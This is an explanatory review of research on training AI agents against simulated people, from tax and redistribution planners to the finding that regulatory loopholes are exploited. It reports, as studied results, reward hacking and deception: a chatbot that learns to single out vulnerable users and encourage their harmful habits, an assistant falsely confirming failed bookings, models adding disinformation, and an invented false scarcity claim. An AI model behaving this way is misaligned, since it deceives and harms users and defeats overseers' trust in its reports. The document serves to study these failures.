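In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to share out money among four players. In each of ten rounds, player i receives eᵢ coins, puts cᵢ of them into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the agent divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins per round, and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the condition.

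The researchers compared the agent's way of dividing the fund, its *mechanism*, with three standard ones:

- *Strict egalitarian*: everyone gets an equal share. A contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, of which the contributor gets back only 0.4, so each player gains by holding back. Contributions fell over the ten rounds.
- *Libertarian*: each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution. Contributions rose, but the rich player stayed far ahead.
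- *Liberal egalitarian*: what counts is the fraction of their coins that players contribute. If ρᵢ = cᵢ/eᵢ is that fraction, P the sum of the four fractions and C the sum of the contributions, player i gets 1.6·C·ρᵢ/P.

Suppose the players receive 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything. The fund grows from 16 to 25.6 coins, and the liberal egalitarian mechanism gives each player 6.4. Each player who put in 2 coins gains 4.4, while the player who put in 10 loses 3.6. In the experiment, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this mechanism, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

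Training the agent on live games would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers built virtual players. Around 4,000 people had played pilot games under a variety of mechanisms. A neural network learned from these games to predict a player's next contribution from everyone's coins, contributions and payouts so far. The votes came from a separate formula. In the pilots, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they had received, so a virtual player chose mechanism A over mechanism B with probability

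1/(1 + exp(−s(R_A − R_B))),

where R is the player's payout divided by eᵢ, summed over the ten rounds, and s = 1.4. The agent's reward was the number of virtual votes it won against the liberal egalitarian mechanism, which had done best in a simulated tournament of standard mechanisms and mixtures of them.

Koster and colleagues note that the agent could try mechanisms unlike any in the pilot data, so the virtual players had to generalise. The Lucas critique applies here. To address the problem, the researchers tested each trained mechanism on new people, added the results to the data, and repeated the process. The final virtual players had therefore learned partly from people who had played under earlier versions of the agent's mechanism.

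The final mechanism favours poorer players who contribute a large fraction of their coins, and gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. New players, who earned real money, played under this mechanism and a rival, then voted on which to continue with. The trained mechanism won 66% of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian mechanism, 61% of 740 against the libertarian and 54.5% of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian. It also won 63% of votes against human referees, who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they received.

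The table shows the trained mechanism's share of the vote in each condition. The last column concerns a rival mechanism that the same team trained on "rational" players.

| Coins of the three other players | Against liberal egalitarian, virtual players | Against liberal egalitarian, real players | Against the rational-player mechanism, real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
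| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

In simulation, the trained mechanism narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian mechanism in every condition, while the results with real players ranged from a probable loss to a clear win. The researchers pooled the two most unequal conditions and found no reliable preference either way. Overall, though, the simulation underestimated support for the trained mechanism, which is the opposite of what the optimiser's curse would produce. Real players supported it more than virtual players did in 11 of the 15 comparisons with standard mechanisms (three mechanisms in five conditions). In comparisons with two of the three standard mechanisms, people's votes also depended on something other than payouts and contributions. The voting formula left this out, but it mostly favoured the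 trained mechanism.

### A mechanism trained on "rational" players

If people just learn to maximise their earnings, a designer doesn't need recordings of how they play. Koster and colleagues tested this by training another mechanism in the same way, but replacing the players that imitated people with self-interested ones. Each self-interested player has a generosity g and contributes eᵢ/(1 + exp(−g)) coins. After each round, it adjusts g in the direction that would have raised that round's earnings for itself, with everyone else's contributions unchanged.

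Of 736 people who tried both mechanisms, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitated players to the one trained on rational players. When players' endowments were unequal, the rational-player mechanism gave most of the money to the three poorer players and little to the rich one. Real people in the rich role soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players the mechanism was supposed to favour.

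The voting formula gives the agent an incentive to neglect the rich player. If the others receive 2 coins each, an extra coin raises a poorer player's R by 1/2 and the rich player's by only 1/10, and the poorer players have three of the four votes. Only the rich player's reaction should stop the agent. If everyone contributes everything and the three poorer players share the whole fund, each of them gets 8.5 coins. But once the rich player stops contributing, the fund shrinks to at most 9.6 coins, or 3.2 for each of them, which is half of what they would get if everyone contributed everything and all four players shared equally.

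The comparison isolates an error in simulated behaviour unusually well, because both mechanisms were trained with the same voting formula and only the simulated contributions can explain the difference. It does not show that training on rational players was worse than no training, since the researchers did not test that mechanism against the three standard ones. These players are rational only in a narrow sense, because they consider only the current round. A better model of self-interest might have helped the agent learn to account for the rich player's reaction.

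When all players received 10 coins, people had no measurable preference between the two trained mechanisms. Koster and colleagues suggest that a rational model may describe people well when the starting conditions are fair. Alternatively, the agent may never exploit the model's error about how an underpaid player would react, because the voting formula gives it no reason to underpay any one player when endowments are equal. The advantage of imitation did not grow steadily with inequality, but each condition had only about 150 votes from groups of four, so chance could account for differences of several points.

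Imitation worked well here partly because the game takes less than half an hour and thousands of people could play it under many different mechanisms. No government can try out dozens of tax systems to collect such data, so the other approach, simulating people who adapt to any tax, is more attractive for economic policy.

### Simulated workers who adapt to taxes

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a tax planner together with the workers it taxes. The workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Some are more skilled and earn more per house. A simulation covers ten tax years. Each year, the planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, and all workers receive an equal share of the revenue.

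Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, an extended version of the work, give a worker's utility as

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's money, L is the total labour, and η > 0 makes an extra coin worth less to a rich worker than to a poor one. The workers learn by reinforcement learning to maximise this quantity under the current taxes. The planner's reward is the increase in some measure of social welfare. In one version, this measure is total income multiplied by equality, where equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

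Training happens on two levels because the planner has to find taxes that work well after the workers have adapted to them. The planner and workers learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. A worker who meets a random 90% tax early in training may learn that working is never worthwhile. In the 2020 version, the workers therefore first learned to earn money without taxes, and the highest permitted rate then rose gradually from 10% to 100%. The 2021 version also exposed them to highly random taxes before the planner began to optimise, so that they would know how to respond to almost any tax it might choose.

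The 2021 experiments show what a planner can miss if it relies on observed behaviour. They compared the AI Economist with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the tax rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G(z))/(1 − G(z) + α(z)·e).

Here G(z) is the average weight that society gives to people who earn more than z, and α(z) is larger when more people earn about z relative to the number who earn above it. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. An ordinary regression on the simulated workers' incomes and taxes gave an estimate of about 0.87 for e, but the formula produced the highest welfare when the researchers set e to about 3. If 1 − G is 0.6 and α is 1, raising e from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 41% to 17%.

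Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to trade. When taxes on high incomes rise, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sell these materials earn less. A regression of each worker's income on that worker's own tax rate misses this effect. In a simpler economy without trade, the AI Economist set almost the same taxes as the formula. With trade, the product of equality and income was higher under the AI Economist than under the formula, by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten, even when the formula used the best elasticity.

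The simulated workers also learned to game the AI Economist's taxes, which had the highest rates on middle incomes. Skilled workers reduced their tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years. Suppose, as a rough version of those taxes, that the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% on the part between 40 and 160, and 10% on everything above. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 coins a year, or 152 in total. If the same worker earns 40 coins in one year and 280 in the next, the total is 4 + 88 = 92. If rates only rise with income, spreading the same income unevenly can never reduce the total tax, and the researchers saw no such gaming under a simplified version of the US federal schedule.

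This gaming helps the designers because it happens during training, so the planner's reward already reflects the lost revenue. The planner's taxes still outperformed the alternatives. Simulated workers who only imitated people recorded under the US tax schedule might never have tried the trick, and the planner could then have proposed taxes that looked good only until real people discovered it.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the simulated workers adapt to each new tax. This is true of responses that the workers can make and have a reason to make. But the designers chose the utility formula, the list of possible actions and the distribution of skills, and these stay fixed. If real people want something different from what the formula rewards, the simulated workers will be pursuing the wrong goal, however well they adapt.

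### Tests with people, and workers with the wrong goals

The 2020 study tested one of its tax schedules on people in the United States, who played in groups of four and earned a bonus based on their utility. The researchers did not retrain the planner, but they made several changes to the game. Players could not trade, because no version of the trading interface was usable enough, and building was the only action that required labour. Players also earned much less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

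In the first batch of games, the AI schedule did significantly better than no taxes on the product of equality and income, and about as well as the Saez and US federal schedules. In the second batch, it did significantly better than all three on a measure that gives more weight to players with less money. In simulation, the full AI Economist had beaten the Saez formula by 16% on the product of equality and income, but it could change its taxes every year. The games used a fixed schedule, which even in simulation had only been competitive with the Saez formula, so the loss of the 16% advantage can't be attributed to people behaving differently.

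The researchers also excluded 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or inactive players. Total income is part of the result, so this filter could hide the effect of a tax that discouraged work. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but a filter based on connection data would have been safer.

Unlike the simulated workers, people often blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The simulated workers did not learn to do this because they could profit from trading with each other, and blocking wasted time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the blocking partly to the lack of trade among people, but also suspect that people intuitively expect to benefit from keeping others away from resources. They explicitly do not endorse their tax schedule for the real economy. The 2021 paper includes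 a similar warning that its results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

*ERMAS* (2021), by Eric Zhao, Alexander Trott, Caiming Xiong and Stephan Zheng, addresses the risk that simulated people have the wrong goals. Ordinary two-level training assumes that each worker does what is best under the programmed utility. ERMAS, short for epsilon-robust multi-agent simulation, instead prepares the planner for any behaviour in which no worker could gain more than a small amount ε by acting differently. It looks for the planner policy π that does best in the worst of these cases:

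maximise over π the minimum over b in B_ε(π) of W(π, b),

where B_ε(π) is the set of such behaviours and W is social welfare.

Allowing slightly suboptimal behaviour also covers some mistakes about people's goals. If a real worker's utility never differs from the programmed one by more than δ, the worker's best choice is within 2δ of the programmed optimum, because the programmed utility can misvalue each of the two choices by up to δ. Training the planner with ε = 2δ therefore covers that choice. In simulated economies, taxes trained this way held up better when the workers' aversion to risk changed. But someone still has to choose ε. If it is too small, the training may not cover something like blocking, and if it is too large, the planner gives up welfare to guard against behaviour that nobody would choose.

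More recent simulators have more people and more kinds of people. *EconGym* (2025) describes the AI Economist as having one task and ten workers, while its own simulator offers up to 10,000 individuals, 11 types of role and calibration to real data. Its agents can be language models or reinforcement learners. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares an extended AI Economist with a population of generative agents under several systems of government. Language models bring back the problem that two-level training was meant to solve, because they learned about taxes from text about existing taxes. They may also all make the same mistakes, and then a larger population doesn't help much. Calibration to real data makes a simulator more accurate for the present economy, but it can't show how people would respond to a tax that no one has paid.

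### When the score leaves something out

The AI Economist scores taxes by multiplying equality by total income, which leaves out how hard people work. Suppose a new tax leaves equality at 0.5 and raises total income from 1,000 to 1,100 coins, but only because everyone works 20% more. The score rises from 500 to 550, although the workers may be worse off by their own utility. There is no evidence that the planner exploited this, and the researchers also trained planners on a measure that includes labour. With ten workers, the two measures led to different taxes.

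*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) extended the AI Economist to COVID-19 in the United States, with a simulation fitted to real data. The 50 states and Washington, D.C. choose how strict their restrictions are, and the federal government chooses how much money to pay people directly. Each government maximises its own weighted combination of health and economic results. The trained policies scored better than the alternatives in simulation, and still did well when the researchers made infection rates higher or lower than expected. This is reassuring about calibration errors, but not about outcomes that the governments' objectives leave out.

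Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied such an omission in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using a different pandemic simulator in which an agent tightens, relaxes or maintains restrictions on a city. The true reward counted health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy reward left out political cost. With larger neural networks, the agent earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some of their other experiments, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain level of capability.

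A more capable agent can do worse because it finds gains that a weaker one misses, including gains at the expense of whatever the score ignores. For instance, it might learn to impose strict rules before infections rise. These could save lives at little economic cost, but voters who see no outbreak may not accept them. The networks in the study were tiny by present standards, so the result is mainly of interest as an early demonstration. It also doesn't hold in general, since a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

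Adding political cost to the reward seems the obvious remedy in this case. The designers knew it was missing because they had removed it themselves, but designers of a real public policy would first have to notice the omission.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Laws and regulations reward or punish things that officials can measure, and the purpose behind them may be only partly written down. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning leads a language model to exploit gaps between a rule and its purpose. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated regulatory environments. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or other institutions closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the remaining 20 place the same loopholes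 in invented worlds.

The trained model is given the regulation, a list of what earns or loses points, and any amendments so far. It writes a plan in ordinary language. Gemini 3 Flash, the simulator, translates the plan into a fixed set of actions, works out their consequences from a written description that the trained model is never given, and adds up the points. A plan that breaks an amendment gets no reward. A valid plan gets a reward of 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank among the valid plans in its group. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, Gemini writes an amendment to close it, and training continues.

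No instruction tells the model to look for loopholes, but the points mostly represent what the person or company in the scenario wants, such as saving money. The model therefore achieves the goal it was given but undermines the regulation's purpose. In usual reward hacking, by contrast, the agent cheats whoever designed its reward. In this framing, the regulation itself is the flawed score.

In the historical environments, the trained model's plans matched 61.25% of the loopholes that institutions had later closed. The researchers compared this with methods that used the same number of plans, 60 per environment, but did not train the model:

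| Method | Historical | Planted | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| One-pass sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the amendments | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

One-pass sampling asks the untrained model for all 60 plans at once. It finds over half of the historical loopholes, and training adds only 7.5 percentage points. The percentages for the historical environments are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests that each environment has ten loopholes and that the difference is 24 loopholes out of 320. Evolutionary search did slightly better than training on the planted loopholes, and evolutionary search and one-pass sampling both did clearly better than training in the invented worlds. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a language model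 finds loopholes when it pursues points than that training makes it much better at finding them.

It is also unclear how much of this is discovery, because the historical loopholes are public knowledge and the model may have read about them. In an environment based on US drug patents, the first amendments that training produced resembled reforms of 2003 and then 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as the model retracing the history of the law, but a model that had read about the reforms and bills could produce the same pattern. In the invented worlds, where memory is less useful, training has no advantage.

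### Exploiting the rules or the simulator

A language model, Gemini, simulates the consequences of each plan, so a plan could also score well because Gemini simulates them incorrectly. That would be an error in the simulator rather than a loophole in the regulation. Liu and colleagues give several pieces of evidence that their model exploited the rules.

People who checked the step in which Gemini translates plans into actions accepted 89.8% of the sampled labels as reasonable. Exploitation is still possible, because training favours whichever errors raise the reward. The check also doesn't show whether Gemini then estimates the consequences correctly.

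In another test, the trained model couldn't reliably tell which of two plans Gemini would score higher. The researchers take this as evidence that it had not learned Gemini's preferences. But an agent can exploit a simulator without being able to predict it, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring plans more frequent whether or not the model can recognise them. The early flight-booking programs, for example, exploited their simulated callers but couldn't judge which of two dialogues was better.

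The best evidence that the trained model isn't just exploiting quirks of Gemini is that 90.85% of its plans for the historical environments matched at least one of the original amendments. Lawmakers and other institutions wrote those amendments without reference to Gemini, so a plan that works only because of a quirk of Gemini should rarely match one. Gemini also judged the matches, but people agreed with its decision on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

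A match still doesn't prove that the loophole earned the plan its points. Plans can be broad, and one plan about airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment. The untrained model's plans from one-pass sampling also matched an amendment 84.34% of the time, before any training could have taught it to exploit the rules or Gemini. A match therefore shows that a plan contains a real loophole, but is weak evidence of what training added.

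In a social media environment where points depend partly on views, the trained model's best score was about 25 times the best from repeated prompting. This gives some reason for suspicion, because there is no real audience and Gemini has to estimate the views. The model may have found a real gap in the rules, or it may have written a plan whose wording leads Gemini to estimate an implausibly large audience.

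Plans that match no amendment are even harder to interpret. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, these made up 12.8% of the trained model's plans in the historical environments and about a third in the other two sets. The researchers count them as novel loopholes, but a plan that only exploited Gemini's mistakes would also end up in this group. Gemini also rated the plans' feasibility in this study. Ratings from another language model would help only if that model did not share Gemini's mistakes.

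Testing the plans on a held-out simulator could better separate the two explanations. The researchers trained five different models on the historical environments, and all of them found loopholes, but Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator every time. If they gave a different simulator the same plans and written consequences, a real loophole should still score high, while a plan that exploited quirks in Gemini's scoring should tend to lose its advantage. Experts in the relevant law could then check the plans that still scored well.

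### Penalties and amendments

Larger penalties may not help if the problem is a gap in the rules. Liu and colleagues varied the penalties in the historical environments from zero to 20 times their original size. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed the share of historical loopholes that the model eventually found. A penalty deters only the outcomes it applies to, and a loophole avoids those outcomes while still defeating the rule's purpose.

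Amendments had a similar weakness. In five environments, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. Most scores peaked early, so the amendments did make high scores harder to reach. But the model kept finding new loopholes, between 12 and 65 per environment by the end. Gemini's amendments had often prohibited a plan's visible form but not its method, so many later plans reused earlier methods in language closer to that of the amendments.

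The researchers suggest that regulators could use the same process to test a rule before it takes effect, with experts checking each proposed loophole. Errors in the simulator matter less here than when an agent designs the rule, because a false alarm wastes an expert's time, whereas a planner that exploits the same error could recommend a harmful rule. But a test that finds no loopholes would not show that the rule is safe. Even after training, the model missed nearly 40% of the historical loopholes, all of which real people or companies had already found.

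## Weaknesses that real people share with the simulation

A more accurate simulator makes it more likely that whatever an agent learns in training, including deception, will also work on real people.

Let S be the average response of simulated people to a policy (such as purchases, votes or thumbs-up), H the response of real people, and B the benefit to those real people, all on the same scale. Then

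S − B = (S − H) + (H − B).

Improving the simulator shrinks S − H, which comes from behaviour errors and judgement errors. It doesn't change H − B, which comes from people responding well to things that don't serve them. A better simulator can even do harm. For example, an assistant gains nothing by claiming that stock is running out if a crude simulated customer ignores the claim, but if the simulated customer is realistic enough to hurry, the assistant learns to make the claim whether or not it is true.

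### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for shared weaknesses. They trained a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict people's next choice in a simple task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

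In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. It did this mostly by assigning the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square. The simulated player chose the target 76.4% of the time, and the 157 real participants chose it 70% of the time.

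Measured from an even split, about three quarters of the effect carried over to people (20 of 26.4 points). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect differences between these participants and the 484 people whose choices had trained the network. The network may also have been wrong about situations that rarely occur without an adversary, a risk the researchers acknowledge and tried to reduce by keeping the network small.

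The adversary needed a model of people in particular. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time. But it steered the network that imitated people to the target only 58.1% of the time, and the adversary for people steered Q-learning there only 55.2% of the time.

The other two tasks gave the adversary different means of influence:

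- *Withholding a response*: People pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and had to hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Both figures leave out people who made 32 errors or more.
- *Trust*: In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could pass any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, left a smaller gap between itself and 155 other people.

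The trust game shows that the same model of people can be used to exploit them or to treat them fairly, depending on the reward. It is also the only one of the three tasks where the adversary clearly profits at people's expense. The first task shows that the adversary can influence people, but not necessarily that it harms them, because a steered participant need not collect fewer rewards than the average of 25 they would get by picking squares at random.

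In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the square-choosing and key-pressing tasks with even smaller networks. They report that people's behaviour before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of magnitude 0.60), and that 36% of people were resistant. They propose using this information to protect people, but an agent could also use it to choose its targets.

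Larger models of human choice are not necessarily better for this purpose. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, on a similar task in which the better of two options changed halfway through. Centaur's choices did not match people's, and in some runs it seemed to switch between the options at random. An adversary trained against such a model might miss real weaknesses and exploit ones that people don't have.

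### Targeting a vulnerable minority

Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their adversary for manipulation, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded a chat assistant only for satisfying its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and had it talk with simulated users for one or two turns. The users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the researchers used to train the assistant.

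The researchers created four situations in which honest or responsible replies might earn worse ratings. In the first, users discussed a harmful habit with a therapy chatbot. In the second, users wanted to book a ticket but did not see that the assistant's booking tool had failed. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked about politics in a way that revealed their own views. When all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback, harmful replies became more common within a few rounds of training. The assistant learned to encourage the habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out risks, and agree with even extreme political opinions.

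Real people would not all reward the therapy chatbot for bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided its users into a vulnerable group, who gave positive feedback to harmful encouragement, and a larger group who did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises the expected reward by a with a vulnerable user and lowers it by b with anyone else, and let p be the share of vulnerable users. An assistant that treats everyone alike gains from harmful replies only if

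p·a > (1 − p)·b.

With p = 0.02, a would have to be more than 49 times b. But suppose that some cue appears in the messages of 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others. Harmful replies to everyone who shows the cue then pay if

0.02 × 0.9·a > 0.98 × 0.01·b,

which requires a to be only a little more than half of b. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that a mostly sensible population would otherwise give. It also hides the harm in averages. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the assistant's scores on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different from the original model's.

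The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation by having another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write background descriptions implying that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and by telling the simulator to rate replies accordingly. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist and reveal themselves, but it doesn't measure how many do. The assistant also targeted gullible users when the descriptions left out that they were gullible, so the targeting did not depend on the assistant reading this.

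Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is plausible. They did not test the assistant on real people, which would have been expensive and, in some of these situations, unethical. Instead, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led language models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions.

The booking assistant's false confirmation could please even users who aren't gullible. Real customers, like simulated ones, can't see that the booking failed, so they could be satisfied until they find out. The weakness they share is a lack of information when they give their rating.

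Two common safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of it in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations worked better in some situations. This filtering stopped the booking assistant from lying about completed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking instead. Reading a trained therapy chatbot's written reasoning did not help much in detecting harm either, because the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

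### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write product advertisements, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two texts, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they would buy from, vote for or like. El and Zou did not write any particular vulnerability into this audience.

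The simpler training method taught the models to imitate the texts that the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught them to predict what the simulated people thought about both texts. The models were instructed throughout to stay faithful to the source material. After training with text feedback, their texts won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with the original models' texts, depending on the model and task.

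GPT-4o then checked 1,024 texts per model and task for five kinds of problem. These are the shares of texts with each problem before and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaigns: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
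| Campaigns: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Posts: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Posts: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, 188.6%, rising from about 17 texts in 1,024 to 49. That increase is too large to be chance. But the same measure fell by 28.9% for Llama, whose posts still contained more disinformation after training than Qwen's.

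Several of the smaller changes are less certain. El and Zou's abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or roughly 23 texts to 27. They averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check. In two of them, the rate was the same before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the remaining run. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the version of Llama trained by the simpler method.

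The labels also cover less, or more, than their names suggest. The disinformation check flagged a text only if it contained a number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. One post, for example, wrongly gave 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78. The check would miss a false statement without a number. The populism check flagged charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which may be unpleasant without deceiving anyone.

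El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of short biographies. Populist language and misrepresentation again increased on average, by 19.3% and 18.0%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The researchers conclude that these last two effects depend on how the audience is described. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the untrained models, which never saw a description of the audience, also scored differently in the two experiments. Before training, Llama's rate of disinformation in posts was 7.78% in one and 5.86% in the other.

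The biographies are an odd way to represent the public, since the two printed examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The gain in simulated sales still carried over to real people. El and Zou showed 38 participants 49 pairs of advertisements, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as its 55.9% in simulation. This agreement is less precise than it looks, because the analysis treats all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made many of them.

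The human test doesn't show that deception helped. If 2.6% of the trained model's advertisements misrepresent the product, the expected number among the 49 is about one. Each pair drew about 19 choices, so even if everyone preferred the deceptive text, it would add fewer than 10 choices to an even split. The trained model received about 57 more than an even split overall, so most of its advantage must have come from texts that GPT-4o did not flag. These may have been clearer or livelier, or they may have exaggerated in ways the check missed.

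Participants also did not learn which claims were false, and no one asked whether they would still want the product if they knew. People and the simulated customer may both be vulnerable to false claims. Someone who sees only an advertisement can't tell that a phone case or watch strap isn't made of the stated material, and GPT-4o-mini also saw only the advertisement when it played the customer. But this study does not establish whether such claims persuade people to buy.

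### Telling a shared weakness from a simulator error

To find out whether real people share a weakness with the simulation, developers have to test a particular tactic, not just a trained agent, because training changes many things at once. They also have to ask people whether the tactic works on them and whether they endorse the result once they know what happened. If the tactic raised the reward in simulation, the diagnosis depends on their answers.

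| Does it work on people who are unaware of it? | Do informed people endorse the result? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Simulator error |
| Yes | Yes | Probably a real improvement |
| Yes | No | Shared weakness |

The online shop's assistant has learned to say that only two coffee machines are left. The shop could randomly assign real customers to this assistant or to an identical one that doesn't make the claim. If the claim makes no difference to sales, real customers don't react to it as the simulated ones did. If it does make a difference and the claim was false, the shop could tell some of the buyers that the warehouse was full and offer them a refund. Buyers who return the machine, or who say they would have waited, are evidence that real people share the weakness. If the claim was true and buyers were glad to know, the assistant gave them useful information.

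The second question is about the person who made the choice. Readers might happily share a misleading post and still endorse it after learning the facts, even though it harms someone else. The score then leaves out that person's interests, which is a scoring gap.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) shows why developers need to ask both questions. Participants made decisions, such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend, with the help of an AI's recommendation and an explanation of which facts had counted for or against it. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict people's decisions. They then altered the explanations, but not the recommendations, until the networks predicted the decisions the researchers wanted.

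With new participants, explanations designed to create bias made decisions significantly less fair to groups such as women or Black defendants. People made better decisions in most tasks when the explanations were designed to help them. The models of people were only 65% to 79% accurate on two-way choices, so even a mediocre simulator can reveal tactics that work on real people.

Participants generally noticed nothing wrong with the altered explanations. Their lack of complaint doesn't count as endorsement, because they didn't know the explanations had been altered. A satisfaction rating doesn't count as endorsement either if the customer doesn't know that their booking confirmation was false. People have to be told what happened before they are asked whether they endorse it.

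Testing is much harder if only a few people are vulnerable. Suppose 20% of customers normally buy, and a tactic raises this to 26%. A test with about 770 people in each group would detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. But if the tactic adds 50 percentage points among 2% of customers and nothing among the rest, the overall rate rises only to 21%, and detecting that requires about 26,000 people in each group. Developers could instead look for users whom the agent treats differently and test the tactic on people like them.

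Such a trial would itself be harmful if it tested harmful advice. Researchers can still show informed people a transcript and ask whether they would want an assistant to talk to them or a relative this way. This shows whether people endorse the tactic without using it on them, but it doesn't show whether the tactic works.

### When the agent changes what people want

The question about endorsement assumes that people's preferences stay the same while the agent acts. An assistant that talks to someone for months may change those preferences, and the person may then sincerely approve of the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to this case.

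In an ordinary Markov decision process, one reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for taking action a in situation s and reaching situation s′ is R_θ(s, a, s′). The same action can therefore earn different rewards under different values of θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as s.

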